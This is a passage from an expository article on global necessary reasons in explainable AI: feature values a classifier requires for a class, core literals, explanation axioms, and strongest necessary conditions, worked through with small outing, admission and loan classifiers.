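# Global necessary reasons: the feature values a classifier requires before it assigns a class

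## Classifiers, classes and necessary conditions

A global necessary reason is a kind of explanation for the behaviour of a classifier, which is a program or mathematical function that sorts inputs into classes. It lists feature values that every input in a given class has, so an input lacking any of them falls into another class. If a bank's model approves only applicants with a stable job, then "stable job" is a global necessary reason for approval, though having one does not guarantee the loan. The idea belongs to the logical branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. Researchers in this branch write explanations as formulas and prove theorems about them.

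### Features, instances and classifiers

A *feature* is a property that takes one value from a fixed list, its domain. Every domain has at least two values, since a property that never varied could not distinguish inputs. A *literal* pairs one feature with one value, such as "temperature = hot". An *instance* gives every feature exactly one value, and the *feature space* is the set of all possible instances. Its size is the product of the domain sizes, so two features with three values each produce nine instances, and thirty yes/no features produce more than a billion. Numerical features such as income fit this scheme once their range is divided into intervals, as Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) suggest in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*.

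A *classifier* is a function from the feature space to a set of at least two classes, so it gives each instance exactly one class, and always the same one. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, also require it to assign every class to at least one instance. This matters for necessity because if a class had no instances, any statement would be vacuously true of "every instance of the class". Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, do not impose this requirement, so in their framework even the impossible condition "1 = 0" counts as necessary for an empty class.

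The definitions also assume that the classifier has already been trained and that only its behavior is being studied. They treat every combination of feature values as a valid case, however unrealistic.

### Nine possible outings

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses a classifier small enough to list in full. Its classes are places to take a friend, and its features are the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). It assigns the beach on hot days. It assigns the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the day is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it assigns the cinema. The table groups the nine instances by class and keeps the paper's numbering.

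| Instance | Temperature | Favourite activity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | hot | climbing | beach |
| x6 | hot | reading | beach |
| x7 | hot | skiing | beach |
| x2 | mild | climbing | mountain |
| x4 | freezing | skiing | mountain |
| x3 | freezing | reading | cinema |
| x5 | freezing | climbing | cinema |
| x8 | mild | reading | cinema |
| x9 | mild | skiing | cinema |

All three beach instances are hot but their activities differ, so "temperature = hot" is the only literal they share. The two mountain instances, x2 and x4, differ in both features, so they share no literal. The four cinema instances share none either, because x3 (freezing, reading) and x9 (mild, skiing) differ in both features.

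None of the mountain and cinema instances is hot, so they do have something in common. But a single literal can't express this, because a literal names one value and "not hot" covers two temperatures. Whether a class has a necessary condition therefore depends partly on which kinds of statement we allow.

### Necessary and sufficient

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" come from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of a locked front door that, short of violence, nobody can open without the key. So if someone opened the door, that person used the key. Using the key is *necessary* for opening the door, and opening the door is *sufficient* for concluding that someone used the key. In general, when "if A, then B" is true, B is necessary for A and A is sufficient for B. This conditional is equivalent to "if not B, then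 not A", so if nobody used the key, nobody opened the door. Both are false only when A holds and B does not.

For classifiers, A becomes "the classifier M gives instance x the class c" and B becomes "x satisfies the condition φ". A condition φ is necessary for c when, for every instance x in the feature space,

M(x) = c → x satisfies φ.

If the arrow is reversed, φ is sufficient for c. The set of instances that satisfy a necessary condition contains the whole class, while the instances that satisfy a sufficient condition all lie within it. Either set may equal the class. A single instance can refute a claim of necessity or sufficiency. For example, x4 refutes the claim that "mild" is necessary for the mountain.

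In the outing table, "hot" is both necessary and sufficient for the beach, but a condition can be one without the other. For the mountain, "mild and climbing" is sufficient but, because of x4, not necessary. Passing the entrance exam is necessary but not sufficient in a college admission classifier that Amgoud and Ben-Naim borrow from Darwiche and Hirth. The classifier has four yes/no features: whether the applicant passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has work experience, and has good grades. It rejects everyone who failed the exam, and also first-time applicants who passed but have neither work experience nor good grades. It admits everyone else.

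That gives sixteen instances, eight of them with a passed exam. The classifier admits seven of those eight and no others, so passing is necessary for admission but not sufficient.

The same case reveals a small error in the explanation of the outing example. The mountain and the cinema have no necessary reason because no value occurs in every instance of either class. Amgoud and Cooper instead attribute this to each value occurring in instances of different classes. That is true of the values in this example, but it bears on whether a value is sufficient. A passed exam also occurs in both classes, seven times among the admitted and once among the rejected, and it is still necessary for admission.

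The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several odd consequences of reading "if" in this purely logical way. One is that anything true in all cases is necessary for everything. "The temperature is hot, mild or freezing" holds in all nine rows of the table, so it is a necessary but uninformative condition for the beach, the mountain and the cinema alike. Because necessary conditions are easy to find, it is more useful to look for the most informative ones.

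The word "reason" is also odd here. The encyclopedia distinguishes a reason why something happened from a reason for thinking that it happened. That someone opened the door is a reason for thinking that they used the key, but it isn't why they used it. In the outing example, "beach" implies a hot day, so a person who hears only "beach" may infer the weather, but it is the choice that depends on the weather. The definition of a necessary reason considers only which values go with which class across the feature space. A decision tree and a neural network that agree on all nine rows therefore have exactly the same necessary reasons, even if they compute their answers differently.

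### Explaining a decision and explaining a class

Most work on explaining classifiers is *local*, meaning that it explains why one particular input got its class. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of Alice, whom a lender turns down because her annual income is $20,000, and who would have been eligible with $35,000. A *global* explanation describes the classifier itself rather than its decision about one applicant. Calautti and colleagues mention the condition that a person must be male to obtain a loan, which would expose a bias in the model as a whole if it held.

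The outing table shows that a feature value can be necessary for one decision without being necessary for the class. The classifier picks the mountain for x2, a mild day with a friend who likes climbing. It would pick the beach if the day were hot and the cinema if it were freezing, so the mild temperature is necessary for this decision. But the mountain class does not require mild weather, because the classifier also picks it for x4, when it is freezing. Someone who read explanations of single decisions as requirements for the class would be wrong about the mountain.

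To check a claim about a class, one has to rule out exceptions anywhere in the feature space, without the given instance that one starts from when checking a claim about a single decision. Calautti and colleagues suggest that the lack of a given instance may make the problem computationally harder.

"Global" has several uses in this field, and some are easy to confuse with the one above. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), in the chapter *Methods Overview*, describes global methods as ones that show how features affect predictions on average. An average can hold despite exceptions, and it changes with the mix of inputs. A necessary condition over the whole feature space must hold for every input, regardless of how common each input is, so a single beach outing on a freezing day would disprove the claim about hot days.

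*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) is a recent example of a probabilistic approach to global explanation. It scores a set of features by the probability that two random inputs which agree on those features get the same class. The paper uses two classes, but the score can also be computed for the outing table, taking all nine instances as equally likely. Two hot instances always get the same class. Two random picks from the three mild instances (one mountain, two cinema) get the same class with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, and the same is true for freezing. Temperature therefore scores (1 + 5/9 + 5/9)/3 = 19/27, or about 0.70, while activity scores 11/27, or about 0.41. Temperature is thus the better single guide to the classifier's behaviour, but the score does not identify a class or a value, so a reader could not infer from it that the beach requires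 heat.

Other authors use "global" in different senses. *Why this and not that?* (2025) reserves "global contrastive explanation" for a description of essentially all the differences between two classifiers. As Calautti and colleagues point out, Bassan, Amir and Katz used the phrase "global necessary reason" in 2024 for another notion. In the 2024 usage, a feature is necessary if changing its value changes the class of every instance. The exam in the admission example is not necessary in this sense, because a first-time applicant with no experience and poor grades is rejected with or without a pass. But the exam is required for admission, and work on necessary conditions uses this second sense, a requirement for a particular class.

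### Where the idea came from

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues sought a theoretical link between explanations and adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a model get it wrong. They defined "absolute" explanations, which guarantee a prediction for every matching instance and refer to no instance in particular, and "counterexamples", which are minimal sets of literals that rule a prediction out. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts whether a restaurant customer will wait for a table, and an estimated wait of over sixty minutes always yields "no". Negating this counterexample gives a necessary condition for "yes", which is that the estimated wait is sixty minutes or less. Necessary conditions were therefore already present in the 2019 work as the negations of counterexamples, but they were not yet a subject of study.

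In 2022, Amgoud and Ben-Naim asked what properties a method for explaining classes should have. They proposed ten axioms, proved that some of them are incompatible, and identified two families of methods that satisfy different conflicting axioms. One family gives sufficient reasons, and the other gives necessary reasons built from literals that every instance of the class contains.

Calautti and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in January 2025, and the paper appeared that November at KR, a conference on knowledge representation. It covers only yes/no features and two classes, but allows conditions that compare features with each other, such as "feature 1 equals feature 2". It also establishes how hard a necessary condition is to check for several kinds of model. In 2026, Amgoud and Cooper gave an axiomatic account of five types of counterfactual explanation, including global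 necessary reasons. Counterfactual explanations describe how a decision could have come out differently. The Italian group's companion study of July 2026, *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026), examines the reverse implication, in which meeting a condition guarantees the class.

These papers belong to two lines of work that developed largely separately. In 2025 Calautti and colleagues wrote that the 2019 paper was the only earlier one they knew of that used their notion of explanation, while Amgoud and Cooper call the 2022 paper the only notable contribution on global counterfactuals to date. As a result, the two lines use some terms differently. For Amgoud and her co-authors a literal is always a feature with a value, whereas Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro also count a comparison such as "feature 1 equals feature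 2" as a literal. "Sufficient reason" is easier to misread, because in the Italian papers a global sufficient reason for a class guarantees that class, while in Amgoud and Cooper's it is a reason *against* the class, so that a mild day is a sufficient reason against going to the beach.

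## Core literals and when a global necessary reason exists

In the outing table, the beach requires a hot day, while the mountain and the cinema require no particular value. Amgoud and Cooper give a definition that tells such cases apart for any classifier. Let M be the classifier and c one of its classes, and treat each instance as the set of its literals. A *global necessary reason* for c is a set E of literals, with at most one literal per feature, such that

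E ≠ ∅, and for every instance y in the feature space, if E ⊈ y, then M(y) ≠ c.

Here E ⊈ y means that y lacks at least one literal in E, which is enough to put y outside the class.

The condition E ≠ ∅ is needed because the empty set has no members for an instance to lack, so it would pass the second test for every class. Calautti and colleagues allow an empty condition but point out that it is always necessary and never useful.

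The set {mild, skiing} is not a necessary reason for the mountain, because x2 lacks skiing and is still a mountain instance. The set would qualify if "lacks at least one" in the definition meant "lacks all", which is an easy misreading. x2 is a mild day and x4 involves skiing, so no mountain instance lacks both. "Mild or skiing" is therefore true of every mountain instance, but a set of required literals cannot express a choice between values.

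### Every reason lies inside one set

A literal is *core* to c if every instance of c contains it. The set of core literals, Core(c), is therefore the intersection of all instances of c. A non-empty set E is a global necessary reason for c exactly when E ⊆ Core(c).

The condition "if E ⊈ y, then M(y) ≠ c" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if M(y) = c, then E ⊆ y". So E is a reason exactly when every instance of c contains all of E, which is the same as E being contained in the intersection of those instances.

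Amgoud and Ben-Naim proved this in 2022 for a definition that admits the empty set. Under that definition, a class with k core literals has 2^k necessary sets, or 2^k − 1 if the empty set is excluded. Core literals never conflict with one another, because the class has at least one instance, which contains them all.

It follows that a combination of literals is necessary only if each of its members is necessary alone, and combinations add no information beyond the single literals. An example in the appendix to Amgoud and Cooper has two features, f1 and f2, each with value 0 or 1. The classifier assigns c1 when both are 0, c3 when both are 1, and c2 when they differ. The only instance of c1 is (0, 0), so its core literals are f1 = 0 and f2 = 0, and it has three global necessary reasons: each literal alone, and the pair. With thirty yes/no features, a class with one instance would have more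 than a billion reasons, all of which follow from thirty literals.

Unlike a necessary condition, a sufficient condition can combine literals that are not sufficient on their own. "Mild and climbing" guarantees the mountain, although neither value does so alone, because adding a literal leaves fewer instances for which the guarantee has to hold. Adding a literal to a necessary condition means that every instance of the class must have one more value, so a set of literals is not necessary if any instance of the class lacks one of them.

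### The admission classifier worked through

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, write the college admission classifier as a formula. It admits an applicant when

exam ∧ (¬first-time ∨ good grades ∨ work experience)

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". They describe two applicants whom it admits:

| | Entrance exam | First-time applicant | Work experience | Good grades |
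|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | passed | no | yes | no |
| Susan | passed | yes | no | yes |

Greg and Susan have only the passed exam in common, so no other literal can be core to Admit. The passed exam is core because the formula is false whenever "exam" is false, so no applicant who failed is admitted. Core(Admit) is therefore {exam = passed}, and this set is the only global necessary reason for admission.

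Two applicants were enough to rule out three features, but confirming the fourth required knowing the classifier's output for all eight instances with a failed exam. Without the formula, someone would have had to run the classifier on each of them.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim contrast core literals with *relevant* ones. A literal is relevant to a class if some instance of the class contains it and would leave the class if only that feature changed. Good grades are relevant to admission because Susan, a first-time applicant without work experience, would be denied without them. They are not core, because Greg is admitted without them. Every core literal is relevant, since an instance that loses one always leaves the class. Admission has four relevant literals (a pass, an earlier application, work experience and good grades), but only the pass is core, so a complete list of global necessary reasons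 omits the other three.

The classifier denies a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither experience nor good grades, so failing the exam is not core to Deny. It also denies an applicant who failed the exam but has applied before and has both experience and good grades. These two applicants share no literal, so Core(Deny) is empty.

### How to show that a class has no reason

A class has no global necessary reason when no literal occurs in all its instances. It does not matter whether its literals also occur in other classes, as the example of the passed exam showed.

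If two instances of a class share no literal, the class has no core literal. For the mountain, x2 (mild, climbing) and x4 (freezing, skiing) are such a pair, and for the cinema, x3 and x9 are. A class can also have no core literal without containing such a pair. Suppose a proposal passes when at least two of three committee members vote for it. Any two successful votes share a supporter, but no member's support is core to success, because the other two can pass the proposal alone. The proof then needs more than two instances. It can start from one instance of the class and use at most one more to rule out each of that instance's literals, so n + 1 instances are always enough for n features.

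The two classes of a binary classifier rarely both have a necessary reason. Suppose class A requires the literal "f = v" and class B requires "g = w". Every instance belongs to A or B, so it must contain at least one of these literals. If f and g were different features, some instance would contain neither. So f and g are the same feature, and v and w are its only two values. The classifier therefore assigns A when that feature is v and B when it is w.

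Any two-class classifier that does more than read one yes/no feature therefore has at least one class without a global necessary reason. Admission requires passing the exam, and the classifier considers more than the exam, so we can tell without checking any denied applicants that Deny has no global necessary reason. With three or more classes, more than one class can have core literals even when the classifier uses several features. In the example with f1 and f2, c1 and c3 both have core literals, and only c2 has none.

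Both classes may also lack a reason. *The number and probability of canalizing functions*, by Just, Shmulevich and Konvalina, counts how often this happens for yes/no features and two classes, though under another name and for another purpose. A function is canalizing if one input can settle the output regardless of the others. Biologists use such functions to model how genes regulate one another. If setting an input to 0 always gives the output 0, then every case with output 1 has that input at 1, so "input = 1" is a core literal of class 1. A classifier is therefore canalizing exactly when at least one of its classes has a core literal.

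The table takes the counts by Just and colleagues and leaves out the two constant functions, which use only one class.

| Yes/no features | Two-class classifiers | With a core literal for some class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| 3 | 254 | 118 | 46% |
| 4 | 65,534 | 3,512 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,294 | 1,292,274 | 0.03% |

The two exceptions in the second row are the classifiers that test whether the two features agree or differ. The share falls quickly as features are added because half of all instances lack any given literal, and if the literal is core, all of those instances must belong to the other class. With five features, that means sixteen instances. If a coin toss decided the class of each instance, the chance that all sixteen fell in the other class would be 1 in 65,536. Multiplying this by the twenty ways to choose the feature, value and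 class gives roughly the 0.03% in the table.

These figures describe functions picked at random, but the functions people study are not random. Kadelka (2025), in *On the number of non-degenerate canalizing Boolean functions*, confirms that canalizing functions become extremely rare as inputs are added, but reports that the vast majority of the regulatory rules in published biological network models are canalizing, even among those with five or more inputs. Neither paper counts trained classifiers. A bank that builds a hard requirement into its lending rules creates a core literal, even if one would be unlikely to arise by chance. The counts show that a global necessary reason is a strong regularity, and that a model with many features is very unlikely to have one by chance.

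### Absence excludes, presence does not guarantee

Amgoud and Cooper write that global necessary reasons identify the feature values that "distinguish" a class "from all other classes". Their example supports this because "hot" is both necessary and sufficient for the beach, but the definition requires only necessity.

The admission classifier denies every applicant without a pass, but it also denies one of the eight applicants with one, so a pass is necessary for admission but not sufficient. If the college admitted only applicants with a pass, an earlier application, work experience and good grades, a pass would still be core to Admit, but the classifier would deny seven of the eight applicants who have one.

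The classifier with f1 and f2 is an even clearer counterexample. Its global necessary reasons include f1 = 0 for c1 and f2 = 1 for c3, but the instance (0, 1) contains both literals and belongs to c2. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's Coherence axiom rules out such cases by requiring reasons for two different classes to conflict, so that no instance can contain both. They proved that the explainers they built from necessary reasons violate this axiom. The 2022 results were therefore already at odds with the claim that these reasons distinguish a class from all others.

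We can check whether the core literals of a class together also guarantee it by counting instances. The core literals fix the values of some features and leave the rest free, so the number of instances that contain all of them is the product of the domain sizes of the free features. The guarantee holds exactly when the class has that many instances. For the beach, temperature is fixed and activity can take three values, which gives three instances. The class also has three, so the guarantee holds. For admission, the exam is fixed and three yes/no features are free, which gives eight instances. The guarantee fails because the class has only seven.

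Research on learning rules from data has long had names for the two directions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) traces them to Michalski, who in 1983 distinguished discriminative rules, which separate members of a category from non-members, from characteristic rules, which list what the members have in common. "If it is an elephant, then it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" is a characteristic rule, although many heavy, grey things are not elephants. A global necessary reason is a characteristic rule without exceptions, but calling it "distinguishing" describes it as a discriminative one. In the beach example, "hot" is both characteristic and discriminative.

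Readers are likely to make the same mistake. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), people tend to interpret an implication as an equivalence. An applicant who learns that admission requires a pass may conclude that a pass secures admission. An explanation that states the requirement should therefore add that some applicants with a pass are turned down.

### What the axioms settle

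Amgoud and her co-authors also approach the subject from the other end, by asking which properties a method of explanation should have and which methods then remain. In the 2026 framework an *explainer* is a function that takes a classifier and an instance and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a set of literals. There are two ways for it to tell the user nothing. It can return no explanation at all, or it can return one explanation that contains no literals. Four of the axioms matter here:

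- **Success:** the explainer returns at least one explanation for every instance.
- **Non-Triviality:** it never returns the empty set as an explanation. The 2022 paper calls this axiom Explainability.
- **Coreness:** every explanation contains only core literals of the instance's class.
- **Equivalence:** instances of the same class get the same explanations.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality if and only if every explanation it returns is a global necessary reason. This follows almost immediately from the intersection theorem. Coreness requires each explanation to be a subset of Core(c), Non-Triviality requires it to be non-empty, and the non-empty subsets of Core(c) are exactly the global necessary reasons.

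The result guarantees that every explanation such an explainer returns is true, but the explainer may leave some out. A function that never returns any explanation satisfies both axioms. A function that returns {hot} for x1 and nothing for x6 also satisfies them, but it violates Equivalence because both are beach instances. The explainer that returns all global necessary reasons satisfies Equivalence because its answer depends only on the class. Completeness, an axiom from 2022, excludes the function that returns no explanations by requiring every core literal to appear in some explanation. Amgoud and Ben-Naim showed that Coreness and Completeness both hold if and only if the literals an explainer uses for a class are exactly the class's core literals. The 2026 paper does not include Completeness among its nine axioms.

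No explainer can satisfy Success, Coreness and Non-Triviality together. For example, the class mountain has no core literal, so Core(mountain) is empty. Success requires some explanation E for this class, and Coreness requires E to be a subset of Core(mountain). E must therefore be empty, which violates Non-Triviality. Any two of the three axioms are compatible, and the table shows how an explainer might answer after dropping the third.

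| Axiom to drop | Explanations for the beach | Explanations for the mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Success | {hot} | none |
| Non-Triviality | ∅ and {hot} | ∅ |
| Coreness | {hot} | {mild, climbing} and {freezing, skiing} |

Dropping Non-Triviality gains little, because the empty set gives no information about the mountain. Dropping Coreness produces informative sets, but they answer a different question. The two sets in the last row are minimal combinations that guarantee the mountain, and neither is required for it.

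The conflict remains if Coreness is weakened to Feasibility, which requires only that an explanation be part of the instance it explains. Amgoud and Cooper prove that Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility are incompatible, using two instances of the same class that share no literal, such as x2 and x4. This also follows from the first impossibility, because Equivalence and Feasibility together imply Coreness. Under Equivalence, an explanation for one instance is an explanation for every instance of the class. Feasibility then makes it part of every one of those instances, so it contains only core literals. The conflict therefore arises for any method that gives a whole class one explanation, drawn from values that each of its members has.

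### What a missing reason means for a user

An explainer that returns all global necessary reasons is correct to return none for the mountain, because for every value of every feature, the classifier picks the mountain at least once without that value. This doesn't make the class arbitrary or hard to describe, since a single sentence covers both mountain instances.

A tool that gives a non-empty explanation for every class must, for some classifiers, list values that the class does not require. Its users need to know this, because the output can look the same whether or not the class requires the listed values. Someone who read {mild, climbing} as a list of requirements would wrongly rule out the mountain on a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing.

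The limits are tightest for decisions with two outcomes, such as approving or rejecting an application. Calautti and colleagues describe two uses for a global necessary reason. For a class that someone wants, it is a condition they must meet. For a class that they want to avoid, it is a condition they can violate to guarantee a different class. If the condition must be a single feature value, a two-class model that does more than read one yes/no feature can support at most one of these uses. The college can tell applicants that they need a pass, but no change to a single feature would get every denied applicant admitted. The opposite is true of a lender that rejects only people who have both a low income and a past default. Both facts are core to rejection, so lacking either one guarantees approval, and approval therefore has no single requirement.

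## What it means to minimise a necessary reason

A class with several core literals has many global necessary reasons. Researchers usually want to keep only the minimal ones, but they define minimal differently. Amgoud and Ben-Naim minimise the set of literals, which leaves the shortest reasons, while Calautti and colleagues minimise the set of instances that satisfy the condition, which leaves the strongest one. These aims conflict because adding a literal makes a condition longer and either reduces the number of instances that satisfy it or leaves that number unchanged.

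### The shortest reasons and the longest one

Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *min-counterfactual explainer*, mCtf, returns every non-empty necessary set that contains no smaller non-empty one. Each core literal is necessary by itself, so these are exactly the sets that contain a single core literal. Their *max-counterfactual explainer*, xCtf, returns Core(c), the only necessary set that no larger one contains.

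The table compares the two explainers on the college admission classifier and on the lender that rejects only people with both a low income and a past default.

| Class | mCtf | xCtf |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection by the lender | {low income} and {past default} | {low income, past default} |
| Admission to the college | {passed exam} | {passed exam} |
| Denial by the college | no explanation | ∅ |

Amgoud and Ben-Naim illustrate their explainers only with the college example. Admission has a single core literal, so the two answers are the same in that example and the difference between them is easy to miss.

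If a class has core literals, both explainers give the same facts, but they suit different readers. The single literals are more useful to someone who wants to avoid rejection by the lender, because the combined set might make them think that both facts have to change. The combined set is more useful to someone who wants to reach a class. If a college required both a pass and good grades, an applicant who saw only {passed exam} would miss half of the requirements. Amgoud and Cooper cite cognitive science findings that people generally prefer short explanations. This favours mCtf, but a short explanation doesn't help an applicant who has to meet every requirement.

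The long set has no redundant literals. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's Irreducibility axiom requires that if any literal is removed from an explanation, some instance outside the class contains all the remaining literals. The set {low income, past default} satisfies this axiom. Without "past default", it would also match a person with a low income and no default, whom the lender approves. The same argument works for any set of core literals. If we take an instance of the class and change the value of the removed literal's feature, the new instance lacks a core literal and so is outside the class, but it still contains the rest of the set.

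The two explainers satisfy different axioms only because some classes, such as Deny, have no core literals. For these classes, mCtf returns no explanation, which violates Success, while xCtf returns the empty set as an explanation, which violates Non-Triviality. Unlike mCtf, xCtf also satisfies Representativity, which requires every instance of a class to contain at least one of the class's explanations, but this is a weak advantage because every instance contains the empty set.

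Amgoud and Cooper write that both explainers return only global necessary reasons. Their definition excludes the empty set, so this claim is false of xCtf for any class without core literals.

### Conditions that compare features

Calautti and colleagues start from ⟦φ⟧, the set of instances that satisfy a condition φ. Logicians call these instances the *models* of φ, which are unrelated to machine-learning models. A necessary condition is more informative about the class when it covers fewer instances outside that class, so a minimal condition in this sense is a most informative one.

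Their conditions are also richer than sets of feature values. All features are yes/no, with values 1 and 0, and the variable vᵢ stands for the value of feature i. A literal has the form

t = t′ or t ≠ t′,

where t and t′ can each be 0, 1 or one of the variables. A condition joins any number of literals with "and". "v1 = 1" is the familiar kind of literal, while "v3 = v4" and "v3 ≠ v4" are relational. An inequality with a value adds nothing new here, because v1 ≠ 0 means the same as v1 = 1.

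Calautti and colleagues left a general "or" out of the language because a list of all the instances of a class, joined by "or", would describe the class exactly but could be far too long to read. Comparisons provide a limited substitute, since "v3 = v4" is true when both features are 0 or both are 1.

They define minimality in two ways:

- **By number:** a necessary condition φ is minimal if no necessary condition has fewer satisfying instances.
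- **By inclusion:** φ is minimal if there is no necessary condition ψ for which ⟦ψ⟧ is a proper subset of ⟦φ⟧.

A condition that is minimal by number is also minimal by inclusion, because a proper subset has fewer members. The converse may not hold, because two sets of instances can overlap without either containing the other. A condition might therefore have no other necessary condition inside it even though there is one with fewer instances.

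If the language allowed only literals that pair a feature with a value, the minimal condition under either definition would be the conjunction of all core literals. The condition Calautti and colleagues call minimal would then be the one that Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *max*-counterfactual explainer returns.

"Strongest necessary condition" is a clearer name and predates this literature. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) credits the first formalisation to Lin in 2001. In that formalisation, the strongest necessary condition in a chosen vocabulary is one that implies every other necessary condition written in that vocabulary. Which condition is strongest therefore depends on what the language can express. Lin limits which variables a formula may mention, while the 2025 paper allows all the variables but limits how a formula may combine them.

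### A loan classifier with three approved applicants

The effect of the language is easiest to see in a small example. The features come from the Calautti and colleagues paper of 2026: stable employment (v1), high income (v2), existing debt (v3) and good credit history (v4). Suppose a bank approves a loan exactly when

v1 = 1, and v3 = v4, and (v2 = 1 or v4 = 1).

Of the sixteen possible applicants, the bank approves three.

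| Applicant | Stable employment (v1) | High income (v2) | Existing debt (v3) | Good credit history (v4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A literal that fixes a feature's value is necessary if the feature's column has that value in every row, and only the v1 column is constant. An equality between two features is necessary if their columns are identical, as they are for v3 and v4. An inequality between two features is necessary if their columns differ in every row, but no two columns do.

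Four features give twenty literals, counting equivalent literals once and excluding those that are always true or always false. Eight set a feature to a value, and twelve compare two features. Only "v1 = 1" and "v3 = v4" are necessary for approval.

| Condition | Applicants who satisfy it | Rejected applicants among them |
|---|---|---|
| Empty condition | 16 | 13 |
| v1 = 1 | 8 | 5 |
| v1 = 1 and v3 = v4 | 4 | 1 |

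The strongest condition that uses only plain literals is "v1 = 1". Adding the comparison halves the number of applicants who satisfy the condition and removes four of the five rejected ones. Neither "v3 = 0" nor "v3 = 1" is necessary, so a list of core literals would not show that debt and credit history matter.

The remaining rejected applicant has stable employment, a low income, no debt and a poor credit history. This applicant satisfies "v1 = 1 and v3 = v4" but fails the bank's last requirement, so the condition is necessary for approval but not sufficient. The 2026 paper gives the same formula as an example of a *sufficient* reason for a loan, for a classifier that it does not spell out. A reader therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether it is meant as a necessary or a sufficient reason.

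No condition in this language covers exactly the three approved applicants. The 2026 paper explains how to count the instances that satisfy a condition. The method sets aside the features whose values the condition fixes and groups the rest, putting features together if the condition links them by equalities or inequalities. An unlinked feature forms its own group. Choosing the value of one feature in a group determines the others, so each group has two possible assignments of values, and g groups give 2^g instances. For "v1 = 1 and v3 = v4", the groups are {v2} and {v3, v4}, so four instances satisfy the condition.

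The number of instances that satisfy a condition is therefore always a power of two, or zero if the condition contradicts itself. A necessary condition for approval has to cover three applicants, so four is the smallest number of instances it can cover.

### How to tell that a condition is the strongest

In larger examples, comparing a condition with every possible rival would take too long. A lemma by Calautti and colleagues makes it enough to look at single literals. It is Lemma 4.1 in their January 2025 preprint and Lemma 3 in the published paper. Let φ be a necessary condition for a class. By either definition of minimality,

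φ is not minimal if and only if some literal ℓ is necessary for the class and φ does not imply ℓ.

Suppose first that such a literal exists. Every instance of the class satisfies both φ and ℓ, so "φ and ℓ" is also necessary. Because φ does not imply ℓ, at least one instance satisfies φ but not ℓ. Adding ℓ removes that instance and adds none, so ⟦φ and ℓ⟧ is a proper subset of ⟦φ⟧ and has fewer members. So φ is minimal neither by inclusion nor by number.

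For the other direction, suppose that φ is not minimal. Then, whichever definition is used, some necessary condition ψ has fewer satisfying instances than φ. So some instance x satisfies φ but not ψ. Since ψ is a conjunction, x fails at least one of its literals, ℓ. Every instance of the class satisfies ψ and therefore ℓ, so ℓ is necessary for the class. But φ does not imply ℓ, because x satisfies φ and not ℓ. The published proof is slightly longer and uses the conjunction of φ and ψ.

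In the loan example, "v1 = 1" fails the test because it does not imply "v3 = v4", which is also necessary for approval. An applicant with stable employment can have debt and a poor credit history. The conjunction "v1 = 1 and v3 = v4" passes because it implies both necessary literals.

The lemma also implies that joining all the necessary literals with "and" gives a strongest condition. The result is necessary and implies every necessary literal, so it is minimal. With n features there are only on the order of n² literals to consider, and the algorithms for computing necessary reasons make use of this.

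### One strongest condition, written in different ways

The lemma gives the same test for both definitions of minimality, so both select the same conditions. Calautti and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising", but explain that joining two conditions in the language with "and" always gives another condition. Suppose φ were minimal by inclusion but another necessary condition, ψ, had fewer satisfying instances. Then "φ and ψ" would also be necessary, and its satisfying instances would form a proper subset of ⟦φ⟧, so φ would not be minimal by inclusion.

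The same property makes the strongest necessary condition unique up to logical equivalence. If φ and φ′ are both minimal, their conjunction is also necessary. If ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦φ′⟧ differed, the conjunction would cover fewer instances than at least one of the two conditions, so that condition would not be minimal. The same instances must therefore satisfy φ and φ′.

If necessary reasons were limited in length, the minimal one would no longer have to be unique. Suppose a tool could show only one literal at a time. For loan approval, "v1 = 1" and "v3 = v4" each cover eight applicants, and neither set of applicants contains the other, so both literals would count as minimal. A designer who wants short explanations therefore has to choose between them on other grounds or show both.

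The most informative sufficient conditions, those that cover as many instances as possible, also need not be unique. "v1 = 1 and v3 = 1 and v4 = 1" guarantees a loan and covers applicants B and C. "v1 = 1 and v2 = 1 and v3 = v4" also guarantees one and covers A and C. No sufficient condition can cover all three applicants, since three is not a power of two, so both conditions cover as many as possible. Merging them would require an "or", which the language lacks. Necessary conditions avoid this problem because they can be combined with "and".

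Equivalent conditions can be written in different ways. For the class whose only instance is (0, 0), "v1 = 0 and v2 = 0" and "v1 = 0 and v1 = v2" are both strongest conditions. If five features must all have the same value, the condition can list all ten pairwise equalities or only four: v1 = v2, v1 = v3, v1 = v4 and v1 = v5. The 2026 paper defines the *closure* of a condition, which lists every literal that the condition implies, and the *canonical form*, which leaves out redundant literals.

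Both kinds of minimisation are therefore possible if strength comes first. The first step is to find the condition that the fewest instances satisfy, and the second is to look for a short way to write it. Reversing the order would discard requirements that the user may need. Even the shortest wording can be long, because a class that contains a single instance described by thirty features needs thirty literals.

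### Empty conditions and empty classes

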